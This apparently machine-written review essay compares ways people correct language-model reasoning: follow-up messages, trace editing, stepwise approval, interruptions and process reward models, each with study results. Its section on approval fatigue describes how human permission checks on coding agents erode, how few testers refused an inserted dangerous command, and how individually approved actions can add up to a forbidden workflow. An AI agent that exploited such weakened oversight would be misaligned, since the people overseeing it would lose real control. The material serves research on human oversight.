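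In two other studies, telling a model where its error was, without correcting it, helped little or made things worse. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini fixed 16.9% of wrong solutions when told only that the answer was wrong. A hint about the faulty step raised this to 19.1%, and marking the suspect words raised it to 19.9%. Giving the true locations apparently did little better. Unlike in backtracking, the whole faulty solution was still in the model's context. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that location hints made all three models worse at fixing their errors. But a model had produced those hints, so many may have pointed to the wrong step.

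In the second of these papers, the strongest model fixed only 17% of its own errors without outside help, while the weaker ones fixed 1.6 to 1.7 times as many. The proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer slips, so their remaining errors are deeper and harder to correct. If so, correcting single steps will become less useful as models improve. Li's results suggest otherwise. For 84% of the errors, the model succeeded in at least three of four attempts when given the same step as a separate question. But the separate question supplied all the premises the model needed, and the model may have gone wrong in the original trace because it lost track of one.

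## Is it better to tell the model about an error or to edit its reasoning?

Editing the reasoning has worked better than telling the model about the error in most direct comparisons, but often by only a few points. In nearly all of these tests, a program found the errors instead of a person. Some of the advantage may come from removing the old conversation. A user who can't edit a trace can do the same by asking the question again in a new conversation and including the correction.

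Dialogue correction leaves the faulty trace in the model's input, while trace editing replaces it. If q is the question, t the faulty trace, f the user's follow-up message and t′ the edited trace, the model samples its new answer from P(answer | q, t, f) in dialogue correction and from P(answer | q, t′) in trace editing.

Keeping the original attempt in context lets the model reuse the correct parts and gives it an example of what to avoid, but the new attempt may resemble the old one.

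### When good feedback doesn't help

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model can gain from near-ideal feedback. A solver model answered a question, and if the answer was wrong, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake. GPT-4.1 mini had the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full worked solution, but a filter stopped it from revealing the answer. The solver then tried again, for up to ten rounds, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them in its prompt. The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, and the nine tasks ranged from trivia to competition mathematics.

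Detailed feedback helped much more than just telling the model that its answer was wrong. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, it raised Llama 4 Maverick's final accuracy by 26.7 points, to 73.3%. But accuracy typically rose for two to four rounds and then levelled off. Even the best models fell short of the accuracy they would have reached by using all the sound feedback, by 15–25% on AIME and 3–8% on GPQA.

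Another model, o4-mini, classified the errors that the two versions of Claude never fixed. Depending on the task, it attributed 63% to 100% of them to Claude's failure to use clear and accurate feedback. Two people checked a sample and agreed with 96% of its labels. But some of these percentages come from very few problems. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, and one of the GPQA figures, 85.7%, would result from six errors out of seven.

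The behaviour on multiple-choice questions is harder to explain away, because models often kept choosing the same one or two options even after the feedback had rejected them. A model that ruled out each rejected option would get every four-option question right by its fourth attempt.

Jiang and colleagues looked for a cause but didn't find one. Confident answers were no harder to correct than less confident ones, and neither familiar topics nor longer solutions explained the problem. Different models kept failing on different questions. Making the solver's output more random had little effect. Sampling 25 answers and discarding those already rejected helped more, but accuracy still fell short of the target.

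Since every attempt had the full history in its prompt, the experiment can't show whether the old attempts were the cause. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) provides better evidence. It split complete instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. Across 15 models, six kinds of task and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was 39% lower on average than when the model received the whole instruction at once. On grade-school word problems, GPT-4.1's score fell from 91.7% to 70.7%. The reasoning models tested, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, deteriorated in much the same way as the others.

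Most of the loss was in reliability. A model's best runs were only 16% worse than before, but the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled. According to Laban and Hayashi, models tended to propose a full solution before they had all the information, and relied too heavily on that solution afterward.

They also tried ending the conversation with a message that restated every instruction. On four of the tasks, this raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1% to 76.6%. When GPT-4o received the same list of instructions in a new conversation, it scored 90.9%. Both times, the final message contained everything the model needed, so the earlier exchanges apparently lowered its score by about 14 points. For GPT-4o mini, the drop was about 18 points. Laban and Hayashi therefore advise users whose conversation goes wrong to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it so far, and then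 start a new conversation.

These simulated users were adding requirements, not correcting mistakes. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also dispute that unreliable models are the cause. They blame a gap between what users mean and how models interpret them. If they are right, a precise correction such as "she sells 13 eggs, not 16" should be less affected, because it leaves little to interpret. The models Laban and Hayashi tested are also well behind those of late 2026, which may handle long conversations better.

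### How Deep Interaction uses an edit

Deep Interaction, the system that Zhou and colleagues built, does more than resend the edited text:

1. The user edits the trace directly, as in a word processor that tracks changes. Suppose the trace reads "To solve this, note that she has 16 eggs. 16 × 2 = 32. 32 − 3 = 29." The user replaces the middle sentence with "She sells 16 − 3 = 13 eggs."
2. A program compares the two versions and divides the text into the part before the edit, the edited part and the part after it.
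3. The program processes each part differently. Before the edit, it cuts filler such as "to solve this" and masks the numbers, to discourage the model from reciting its old solution. It puts double asterisks around the edited part for emphasis. It deletes everything after the edit except section headings, since those lines may depend on the error.
4. A second language model condenses what is left into a short hint.
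5. The system sends the question and the hint to the original model as a new request, without the earlier conversation.

In the egg problem, the new request contains neither 32 nor 29. The second model can be a large model prompted with a few examples or a small one trained for the task. To make training data for the small model, the researchers had a model repeatedly shorten a hint as long as the shorter version still led to a correct solution.

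The clean-up isn't always complete. In one of the paper's examples, a string over pulleys joins weights of 10 and 6 newtons. The model assumed that the weights were at rest or moving at a constant speed. This would require the string to pull with 10 newtons and 6 newtons at once, so the model took the average, 8. The user's edit explained that the heavier weight pulls the lighter one along, and that the 4-newton difference accelerates both in proportion to their mass. The lighter weight's share is 4 × 6/16 = 1.5 newtons, so the string pulls with 7.5. The model solved the problem with the condensed hint, even though the hint kept the mistaken phrase about rest or constant speed alongside the correction.

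### What editing gained

The main tests used Qwen-VL-Max, a model that can read images, on three sets of questions. ScienceQA is fairly easy, Gaokao-MM consists of Chinese university-entrance questions with images, and STEM20K has 5,000 hard questions in each of mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. The table gives the percentage of questions for which at least one of two runs produced a fully correct answer and reasoning.

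| Questions | No correction | Dialogue, one round | Editing, one round | Dialogue, four rounds | Editing, four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 89.1 | 94.3 | 97.1 | 98.1 | 99.1 |
| Gaokao-MM | 68.0 | 80.8 | 87.0 | 88.9 | 93.4 |
| STEM20K | 54.2 | 65.2 | 74.9 | 80.4 | 86.7 |

On STEM20K, one round of dialogue repaired 24% of the failed solutions, and one round of editing repaired 45%. Editing's lead shrank from 9.7 points after one round to 2.8 after three, then grew to 6.3 after four. In a separate "expert" mode, where professional users could do part of the calculation themselves, editing reached 82.4% after one round.

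Zhou and colleagues also measured how often the model got the targeted step right after a correction. On STEM20K, the percentages were:

| Subject | Dialogue | Editing |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 55.2 | 72.2 |
| Physics | 50.2 | 67.4 |
| Chemistry | 48.6 | 71.2 |
| Biology | 45.4 | 62.6 |

About half of all corrections made in dialogue failed at the step they addressed. The paper's claimed improvement of more than 25% is relative, and the gains in this table are 17 to 23 percentage points. Both methods had trouble when the model had misread an image.

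The advantage was smaller with other models. After one round, editing led dialogue by 4.0 points with GPT-4o, 6.5 with Gemini 2.0 and 4.2 with Claude 3.7. Among the open Qwen2.5-VL models, the lead on Gaokao-MM was 1.2 points for the smallest and 4.2 for the largest.

Much of the gain seems to depend on how the system prepares the text. When the system didn't treat the three parts separately, the correction rate on Gaokao-MM fell by 23%, and without the condensing model it fell by 18%. Someone who edits a worked solution by hand and pastes it into a new question would probably get less of the benefit. The comparisons also omit the simple alternative of asking the question again with the correction but without the old trace, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the edit and how much from starting over.

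Editing used about 40% fewer tokens than dialogue, because dialogue resends the whole history each time. If a question takes 100 tokens, each solution 500 and each correction 50, the input after the fourth correction is 100 + 4 × 550 = 2,300 tokens. With editing, the input is the question and a hint of perhaps 150 tokens, or 250 in total, however many rounds came before. The 40% saving is relative to a dialogue system that never shortens its history, and it leaves out tokens spent on questions that the method never got right.

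A corrected trace may also be more useful afterwards. When the researchers asked the same question again, the model was right 92% of the time with the final corrected trace and 61% with the full dialogue. When they changed the numbers in the question, it was right 59% of the time with the trace and 27% with the dialogue.

Most of Deep Interaction's lead disappears when the competing method also lets a person steer the reasoning. In a separate comparison over five rounds, Deep Interaction reached 96.8%, while two methods in which the model corrects itself reached 87.3% and 90.6%. Interactive Reasoning, Pang and colleagues' editable tree, reached 96.1% and was 0.1 points ahead after the fourth round. Letting a person change the reasoning may therefore matter more than how they change it.

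### Who supplied the corrections?

Zhou and colleagues first tested 400 questions by hand, but most of the results above come from a simulated user, a program that compares the model's solution with the reference solution and writes a correction if they disagree. The results therefore show that a model can follow good edits, but are much weaker evidence that people would supply them.

To compare the program with people, the researchers had students from highly ranked universities correct the model on 200 of the hardest problems. Within four rounds, the students' corrections led to 172 right solutions, and the program's led to 150. This is encouraging, but the model had already failed on all 200 problems, so the students didn't have to decide whether a solution needed correcting. The program's total also rose by exactly 50 per round, from 0 after the first to 150 after the fourth. This suggests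 the researchers selected the problems by how many rounds the program had needed. If so, the comparison provides little evidence about a normal mix of errors.

The simulated user also made mistakes. In one of the paper's sample dialogues, the model had to compare two power sources on a graph of voltage against current, where a steeper line means a higher internal resistance. The model stated this rule correctly but misread which line was steeper, and repeated the misreading when the simulated user suggested checking it. The simulated user then told it, wrongly, that a steeper line means a lower resistance. The model accepted the false rule and reached the right answer. In another dialogue, both coordinates of a point needed to change sign, but the simulated user at first mentioned only one. The model changed only that one and needed another round of feedback. If such messages were common,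 bad feedback caused some of dialogue's poor results.

The power-source example also shows how readily a model can accept a bad correction. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that editing carries this risk too, and that the model may rationalise the user's mistake. Their system could well increase that risk. If a user changed 16 − 3 = 13 to 16 − 3 = 12, the program would put the wrong line in asterisks and delete the later lines that might have contradicted it. The paper doesn't measure how often this happens.

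The small condensing model can distort even a good edit before it reaches the model being corrected. In a test of 617 edits, it preserved the user's correction 87.2% of the time. The correction succeeded in 89.0% of those cases, and in 69.6% of the cases where it was distorted.

Editing did better than dialogue in a preliminary user study. The average time per correction was 14.2 for editing and 19.7 for dialogue, and users rated their overall satisfaction at 7.6 and 6.0 respectively. The paper gives neither the unit of time nor the number of participants, so these figures are weak evidence.

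### Can a message cancel a bad premise?

*Co-FactChecker* (Sahnan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) presents a theoretical argument for editing the model's reasoning and a system for professional fact-checkers. The system searches for evidence about a claim, and a reasoning model writes a trace and a verdict such as "mostly false". In one example, the model treated an unreliable source as evidence and did not distinguish a ban on assault weapons from a ban on all guns.

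The fact-checker describes the problems in ordinary language, and a small editor model turns each comment into a change to the trace. It can remove or rewrite a step, or add guidance at the end. The reasoning model then continues from the edited trace as if it had written all of it. This requires direct control over the model's text, and the researchers used open-weight models.

Their argument is that dialogue can only add text, while editing can also remove it. Let e be a wrong premise in the trace, and L(s) the expected loss, or roughly how wrong the verdict is likely to be, when the model works from the text s. Let L* be the lowest loss possible for any text without e. The central assumption is that as long as e is present and still influences the verdict,

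L(s) ≥ L* + β, with β > 0

An edit can delete e and bring the loss down to L*, but a follow-up message leaves e in place, so the loss stays at or above L* + β however informative the message is. The argument also assumes that a model loses the same amount of information interpreting dialogue as it does interpreting edits.

The mathematics is sound, but the result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the wrong line still influences the model's answer. Suppose the line 16 × 2 = 32 is still in the conversation and the user has pointed out that the woman sells 13 eggs. A strong model would probably answer 26 whether or not the old line was there, in which case the line would have no influence and the theorem wouldn't apply. In the pulley problem, the model found the right answer with the bad premise still in its prompt. Sahnan and colleagues recognise that a premise's influence is an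 empirical question, which can be tested by deleting the premise and seeing whether the verdict changes. β could also be very small, and the theorem concerns the best possible edit, which a small editor model may not find.

Their experiments give the argument only modest support. They used two sets of published fact-checks: ExClaim, with 987 claims, and AmbiguousSnopes, with 172 claims that are neither fully true nor fully false. A simulated expert with access to the published article supplied the feedback. The table shows F1 scores for the verdicts. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the system's labels that are right with the share of the true labels it finds.

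| Method | ExClaim | AmbiguousSnopes |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Dialogue | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Dialogue, with an instruction to edit the trace | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Guidance added to the trace, nothing removed or rewritten | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Full trace editing | 0.28 | 0.32 |

Trace editing led dialogue by 0.04 on both sets, but the 95% confidence intervals for this lead include zero (−0.04 to 0.12 on ExClaim and −0.001 to 0.14 on AmbiguousSnopes). The method in the fourth row left the wrong steps in the trace, yet it kept half of the lead over dialogue on one set and three-quarters on the other. This fits poorly with the theory, and where the feedback goes may matter as much as whether the bad premise is removed. The third row suggests that asking a model in conversation to revise its own trace is a poor substitute for editing the trace directly.

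The lead also depended on the model. On AmbiguousSnopes it was 0.08 with a 14-billion-parameter model and 0.02 with a 70-billion-parameter one. Zhou and colleagues found the opposite within the Qwen family, where larger models benefited more from editing. The studies tested so few models, on such different tasks, that neither trend is a good guide to current systems.

Editing had a clearer effect on the trace itself. On ExClaim, edited traces scored 0.36 for how well they matched the published article, compared with 0.23 for dialogue traces. Dialogue was at a disadvantage because each reply contains only part of the reasoning. A summary of all the dialogue traces scored 0.32.

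For the human evaluation, Sahnan and colleagues recruited two professional fact-checkers and three researchers. Each participant worked on a randomly chosen claim from a set of 14, giving three rounds of feedback with each method. Overall, they preferred editing. They found it less effort, and they liked having one coherent trace that they could reuse. In dialogue, the model sometimes lost track of the claim it was supposed to be checking. But there were also several ties. One participant found dialogue easier and took a couple of rounds to realise that the system was revising the trace in place. For another, the editor misinterpreted a comment and made the wrong change, and the reasoning was then hard to get back on track. When asked whether this kind of collaboration would speed up fact-checking, the participants gave an average score of 3.3 out of 5, where 3 meant that it had potential.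 Five people are too few for a reliable comparison, though their responses are useful feedback on the design.

### Editing a graph or a whole conversation

*Vis-CoT* (Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues, 2025) shows the model's reasoning trace as a graph with one node per step. Users can flag a step as wrong, prune it along with everything that follows from it, or graft on a step of their own. The model then continues from the valid steps. In one session, the model had to count the legs on a farm. It correctly reached 98 for the animals, then added two for the farmer. In less than 15 seconds, the user pruned the last two steps, which left 98 as the answer.

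The study used Llama-2-70B, an old model by current standards, and had 24 participants with backgrounds in computing or related fields. Accuracy rose from 74.8% to 91.7% on grade-school mathematics, from 79.5% to 94.1% on StrategyQA, and from 68% to 92% on planning tasks. Users made 2.1 changes per task on average and took 285 seconds, compared with 411 seconds in the control condition.

Participants in the control condition, however, could see the trace but could only accept the answer or generate a new one from scratch. The study therefore shows that being able to intervene is better than trying again blindly, but it doesn't address whether editing is better than dialogue. Many participants could presumably have solved the grade-school problems themselves, which would make wrong steps easy to spot. Participants also trusted the system much more when they could intervene (4.6 out of 5, compared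 with 2.8), but the study didn't test whether they trusted wrong answers more as well. Pather and colleagues note that users may miss subtle errors or steer the model toward a wrong answer they already believe.

Editing becomes harder when an error has spread through a long conversation. If the model has already written "she earns $29" in a summary, deleting 16 × 2 = 32 from the original trace leaves the wrong total in the summary. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* (Conklin and North, 2026) describes a workspace designed for this problem, which would keep the original conversation and create a separate branch for each edit. Before the model continued, the workspace would show the user the remaining text and mark later passages that might depend on the deleted one. The current prototype only lets users view and navigate the reasoning. Edits that change what the model does next are still a proposal,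 and there are no results yet.

The design also has to follow providers' rules. Moonshot AI, for example, requires developers using Kimi K3 to send back each of the model's messages in full, including the reasoning. If a provider doesn't support an edit, the workspace would have to start a new request.

Conklin and North plan to compare targeted edits with ordinary follow-up messages, giving both the same generation budget and repeating each continuation several times. They also plan to record whether deleted content comes back and whether the edit disturbs requirements unrelated to the error. Delafor, Gendron and colleagues (2024), in *ReActIn*, had already planned to compare two methods, replacing a model's steps with a user's rewritten versions and sending the user's feedback as a message, but they reported no concrete findings.

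## Should the model stop for approval after each step?

For most tasks, the model probably shouldn't stop for approval after each step. Stopping lets a person correct a mistake before later steps build on it, but in controlled trials, step-by-step approval has made people feel more in control without reliably making the results more accurate. Pausing at a few well-chosen points looks more promising, especially early in a long task.

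If the model stops for approval after each step, a reviewer of the egg problem can change the first step from 16 × 2 = 32 to 16 − 3 = 13, and the model then continues with 13 × 2 = 26.

### What the pauses gain

Suppose a trace has n steps, each right with probability p, and a single wrong step makes the answer wrong. A reviewer catches and repairs a share c of the wrong steps, but also spoils a share s of the right ones by "correcting" them. If the steps are independent, the chance that the whole trace is right is

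[p(1 − s) + (1 − p)c]ⁿ

With 20 steps that are each 97% reliable, an unreviewed trace is correct 0.97²⁰ = 54% of the time. A reviewer who corrects 70% of the errors and introduces none raises this to 0.991²⁰ = 83%, but the model has to pause 20 times. The table shows results for other conditions.

| Review of a 20-step trace | Pauses | Trace right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 54% |
| Every step, 70% of errors caught | 20 | 83% |
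| Every step, 40% caught | 20 | 70% |
| Every step, 70% caught, 1% of right steps spoiled | 20 | 69% |
| Every step, 70% caught, 2.5% of right steps spoiled | 20 | 51% |
| Every second step, the others unread, 70% caught | 10 | 67% |
| After every fifth step, 70% of faulty five-step blocks repaired | 4 | 84% |
| Once at the end, 70% of faulty traces repaired | 1 | 86% |

False alarms matter so much because nearly all the steps are right. An average trace contains 0.6 wrong steps and 19.4 right ones. A reviewer who objects to 5% of the right steps raises about one false alarm per trace and catches only 0.42 wrong steps. The false alarms do no harm if the model defends its step or the replacement is also right. But if half of them turn a right step into a wrong one, the trace is right less often than with no review. Review breaks even when it spoils about one right step in 46.

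In the last two rows, fewer pauses give slightly better results because a reviewer at the end has to succeed only once, whereas a stepwise reviewer can miss a different error at each pause. These rows are based on the doubtful assumption that a person can repair a faulty 20-step trace as reliably as a single faulty step. At a 40% repair rate, one check at the end gives 73%, and it needs a repair rate of at least 64% to match the 20 pauses.

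Stepwise review therefore improves accuracy only if people judge single steps considerably better than long passages. Its more certain advantage is that it reduces rework. When a check at the end reveals a mistake, the model has to redo everything from the first wrong step onward, which averages 11 or 12 steps in this example.

### Where to put the pauses

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) treats when to pause as a scheduling problem. (This is a different group from the one behind Deep Interaction.) The study looked at AI agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions such as clicks and searches. When eight people supervised such agents, they usually checked the result, searched from the beginning for the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest.

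The researchers turned this pattern into a formula. If the user has verified everything up to step i and the next check comes after step j, the expected time to finish is

T(i, j) = C + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [D + F + R + V(m − 1)]

C is the time the user needs to confirm the result at step j. D, F and R are the times needed to diagnose the error, explain the fix and redo the work from step m to step j. V(j) is the shortest expected time to finish from step j once the user has verified it. The sum covers every step m between i and j where the first error could occur. A program starts at the end of the task and works backward to find the checks that minimise the total.

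In one example, five steps have reliabilities of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, and every check, inspection and repeated action takes the same amount of time. Once the user has verified step 1, the best schedule is to check after steps 2, 3 and 5, with no pause after step 4.

The researchers then had 48 people supervise simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. With scheduled checks, participants finished in 229 seconds on average, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took when they checked only at the end. Each check also took 38% less time, because there was less to review. Thirty-nine participants preferred the scheduled checks, and 77% disagreed that the pauses disrupted their work.

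Nearly all of the time saved came from early errors. The checks reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

Users of a reliable agent would probably save less time than the reported average. Every run in the time comparison seems to have contained an error, but by the researchers' own reliability figures, about a third of runs would have none. In those runs, the pauses would only add time. The researchers also assumed in their model that a user who checks a step always judges it correctly. In the earlier study with eight people, participants failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 trials. In three of these, they had noticed something was wrong but expected the agent to correct itself later.

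The trial had no group that confirmed every step, so it can't show how much worse that would have been. One of the eight early participants said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself."

### Asking about everything or only about gaps

The model can interrupt the user less by writing all its steps first and asking for approval once, before it gives the answer. *Co-CoT* (Yoo, 2025) proposes a prompt for this. The model numbers its steps, shows the whole chain, and asks whether the user wants to edit, delete or replace any of them. After an edit, it recalculates the later steps that depend on the change. It must not give a final answer until the user confirms the chain.

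In the egg problem, the user would see both faulty lines and could write "Replace Step 1 with 16 − 3 = 13". The model would then recalculate step 2. Yoo also proposes recording such edits so the model can adapt to the user's habits.

Yoo's Co-CoT paper contains one worked conversation, about how language models can treat minority dialects fairly. The user asks the model to recognise that underrepresentation in training data doesn't explain all dialect variation, and later to have native speakers assess the output. The revised plan is more thorough, but the question has no right answer to check it against. Zhou and colleagues, who built Deep Interaction, object that Co-CoT lacks implementation detail and empirical validation. Their objection is largely fair. The prompt is complete enough for anyone to try, but Yoo reports no experiment and describes the learning component in only a few lines.

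Deep Interaction also considers a system that pauses at each step for confirmation. It rejects this design because the repeated pauses and feedback would be cumbersome, although elsewhere it describes such pauses as ideal. The objection is about effort, and in the paper's comparison, Interactive Reasoning, which also stops to ask the user questions, came within a point of Deep Interaction's accuracy.

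An early version of Hippo, Pang and colleagues' prototype of Interactive Reasoning, had the same problem. It stopped at every node of its reasoning tree, which took too much of the user's attention. The later version stops only where GPT-4o determines that the user's input is needed, such as the budget for a trip. It also skips questions that closely resemble earlier ones.

The study with 16 people compared Hippo with the same kind of reasoning shown as plain text, which participants could also edit. On a seven-point scale, their sense of control averaged 5.75 with Hippo and 4.19 with the text. Their awareness of the model's assumptions was also higher with Hippo, at 6.25 compared with 4.69. Satisfaction with the final response did not differ significantly.

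Participants rarely edited Hippo's tree unless it asked them something, and with the plain text only four typed anything of their own, so being able to intervene was apparently not enough to make people do so. But one participant said that repeated requests for confirmation made the model seem "not that good". Hippo also did not clearly make people more careful readers. Compared with the plain text, seven were more cautious about the final response after using Hippo, seven were less cautious, and two were neutral.

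Hippo pauses to ask the user for information that the model can't get any other way, such as a budget, whereas stepwise confirmation asks the user to check the model's logic. Hippo's pauses can therefore be worthwhile even for someone who would never notice a faulty calculation.

### Approving steps or whole stages

Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2024) compared step-by-step and stage-by-stage review in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*. Eighteen people with data analysis experience used three systems that ran on GPT-4 Turbo. The stepwise system split the task into subgoals. For each one, the user could edit the model's assumptions before it wrote the code, then inspect the result. The phasewise system handled the entire task in three stages: assumptions about the data, a plan, and the code. The third system was an ordinary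 chat.

The researchers altered the data so that the model always failed without help. In one task, the model overlooked sub-brands when asked for a company's best-rated products. Each participant did two tasks with each system.

| | Chat | Stepwise | Phasewise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks not completed, of 36 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Hints needed about remaining errors | 13 | 8 | 10 |
| Average time, in minutes | 9 | 10 | 11 |

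The differences in hints and time were not statistically significant, and there were too few unfinished tasks to compare. But participants felt significantly more in control with both structured systems than with the chat, and found it easier to verify the results. The pauses may not be the only reason, because the structured systems also let users edit the code and ask side questions about it.

Some participants said that small steps made them think about unusual cases as they went along, but several disliked not knowing what the model would do next. One felt less need to validate the result after inspecting every step. That could be a mistake, because steps that are each reasonable can still answer the wrong question. In 31 of 108 attempts across all three systems, participants said they had finished while errors remained.

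A much larger experiment in *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested approval of the plan separately from approval of the actions. In it, 248 people used an agent based on GPT-3.5 for six simulated tasks, such as setting an alarm or booking a flight. Some could edit the agent's plan before it started, some had to approve each action, and others did both or neither. Those who had to approve actions could also reject one with feedback or specify another. The table shows how often the final result was correct.

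| | Agent acts alone | User approves each action |
|---|---|---|
| Plan used as written | 54% | 53% |
| User can edit the plan | 47% | 56% |

None of these overall differences was significant, but the results for individual tasks are more informative. In a currency task, the agent's plan put two transactions into one step, and the agent carried out only one of them. People who could edit the plan completed the task 10 to 13% of the time. Nobody else completed it, including those who approved every action, because the agent never asked them to approve the missing transaction.

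A trip-planning task had the opposite problem. The plan was sound, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. When people had to approve each action, accuracy rose significantly, from 6% to 23%, but most participants still ended up with the wrong trip.

Editing also damaged good plans. The alarm task started with a correct plan, and the agent succeeded 95% of the time on its own. When people could edit the plan before the agent carried it out alone, the success rate fell to 75%. The strict format, which required each main step to correspond to exactly one action, may explain part of the drop. It is still an example of the false-alarm problem from the arithmetic above, because when the model's work is already right, a person's changes can only leave it right or make it worse.

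Participants were also poor at telling good plans from bad ones. Among those who could not edit the plans, 79 to 97% trusted the outcome of each flawed plan, depending on the task and condition. Involvement increased participants' mental load. The agent was weak by the standards of late 2026. A current model would make fewer mistakes of this kind, so reviewers would have less to fix and would be more likely to spoil work that was already correct.

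### Approval fatigue

Coding agents provide the best evidence of what happens when people face many approval requests. An agent may ask the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, these requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. About a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests.

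A 97% approval rate doesn't show that people approve requests unread, because most commands are probably safe. If 97% of a model's reasoning steps were correct, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. The rejected plans are also ambiguous, because a user may have found an error or wanted something else.

For a more direct test, the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. A reviewer who caught 13.6% of reasoning errors would raise the accuracy of the 20-step trace from 54% to only 59%.

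The study supports Anthropic's decision, already under way, to replace most of these requests with an automated check. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a bad command could not harm their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. But the decline over a session is hard to dismiss, and it is what one would expect if repetition wears down attention.

Other work suggests that users are only partly to blame. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems involving agents and files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the actions were approved automatically, a setting some users had turned on to escape hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request gave too little information for the user to judge it. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but can authorise any code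 inside that script.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval requests in current products show only a raw command on a single line. Requests to approve file edits and plans tend to be more informative. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. A user could approve several actions that each look harmless but together do something the user would have refused.

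Approving an action is also a different task from checking reasoning, because a reasonable approval decision depends mostly on the harm the action could do. A safe command can rest on bad reasoning, and a step such as 16 × 2 = 32 is harmless even when it is the wrong step for the problem. The catch rates for dangerous commands therefore can't be applied directly to reasoning errors. Repetition probably affects both tasks similarly, since a stepwise reviewer also sees a long run of mostly correct items.

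Repeated approvals also don't show that the steps were good. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that such approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving. A developer who used every unrejected step as a positive training example would reinforce some of the model's mistakes.

### Letting the user interrupt

The model can keep working without pausing and let the user interrupt when necessary. This avoids needless approval requests, but the user has to watch. In the early study by Zhou, Roy and colleagues, six of eight participants said they were still unsure when to check, even though they could take control at any time.

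The model also has to respond properly to the interruption, which can be difficult. *SteerSearch* (Thakur, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied small models that answer questions by searching for information. In one example, a model looking for the team Louis Dunbar played for finds the Harlem Globetrotters. The user then asks how many countries the team has played in. A model trained only on questions that stay fixed may search for the number, find it, and still answer "the Harlem Globetrotters".

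To prevent this, the researchers trained models on searches that a program interrupted at varying points with new questions. If a model answered an earlier question too soon, the program removed that answer before the search continued. The reward depended on the answer to the last question. On a test with similar interruptions, models trained to search without interruptions had an average accuracy of 11.1% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 36.6% for a newer one with 4 billion. Training with interruptions raised accuracy to 31.3% and 44.6%. Adding a reward for reasoning that moved toward the new question raised it to 39.6% and 45.1%.

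Leaving completed answers to earlier questions in the text did more harm than leaving unfinished reasoning there. This fits with dialogue correction, where a model's old solution can make it more likely to repeat the same answer. It also suggests that interrupting the model before it has reached an answer is safer than interrupting it afterward.

No people took part in the interruptions that Thakur and colleagues tested, and the new messages changed the question instead of correcting a mistake. They did not test a case where a user breaks in with "she eats 3 of the eggs first" to correct the model's reasoning about the same question. Their models were also far smaller than the hosted ones that now accept messages mid-response.

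## How do people's judgements of single steps train a model?

Developers usually use people's judgements of single steps to train a second model, called a process reward model, to predict such judgements for new traces. They can use its predictions to pick the best of many candidate answers, or as a reward when they train the model that writes the answers. In mathematics, this method has reduced faulty steps and, with enough labels, wrong answers. But the best-documented training method for current reasoning models relies mainly on automatic checks of the final answer, and has people revise example traces instead of labelling steps.

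### Similar answers, fewer faulty steps

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They used a language model with 70 billion parameters.

For outcome feedback, the model wrote 96 traces per problem. The researchers kept those that ended in the right answer, trained the model on them, and repeated this up to five times. Each problem needed only a number as its label. For process feedback, they trained the model to imitate the dataset's human-written worked solutions. These count as process feedback because they show what every step should be, although nobody judged the model's own steps at this stage.

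The researchers measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a right answer came with at least one wrong step. They ignored the steps behind wrong answers, since anyone with an answer key can discard those answers. In one example, the question is how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice on each outing. The model correctly answered 12, but wrote in its trace that "there are 2 days in a day".

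| Training | How the system chose among 96 candidates | Wrong answers | Faulty traces among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Outcome feedback | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Human-written solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
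| Human-written solutions | Reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |

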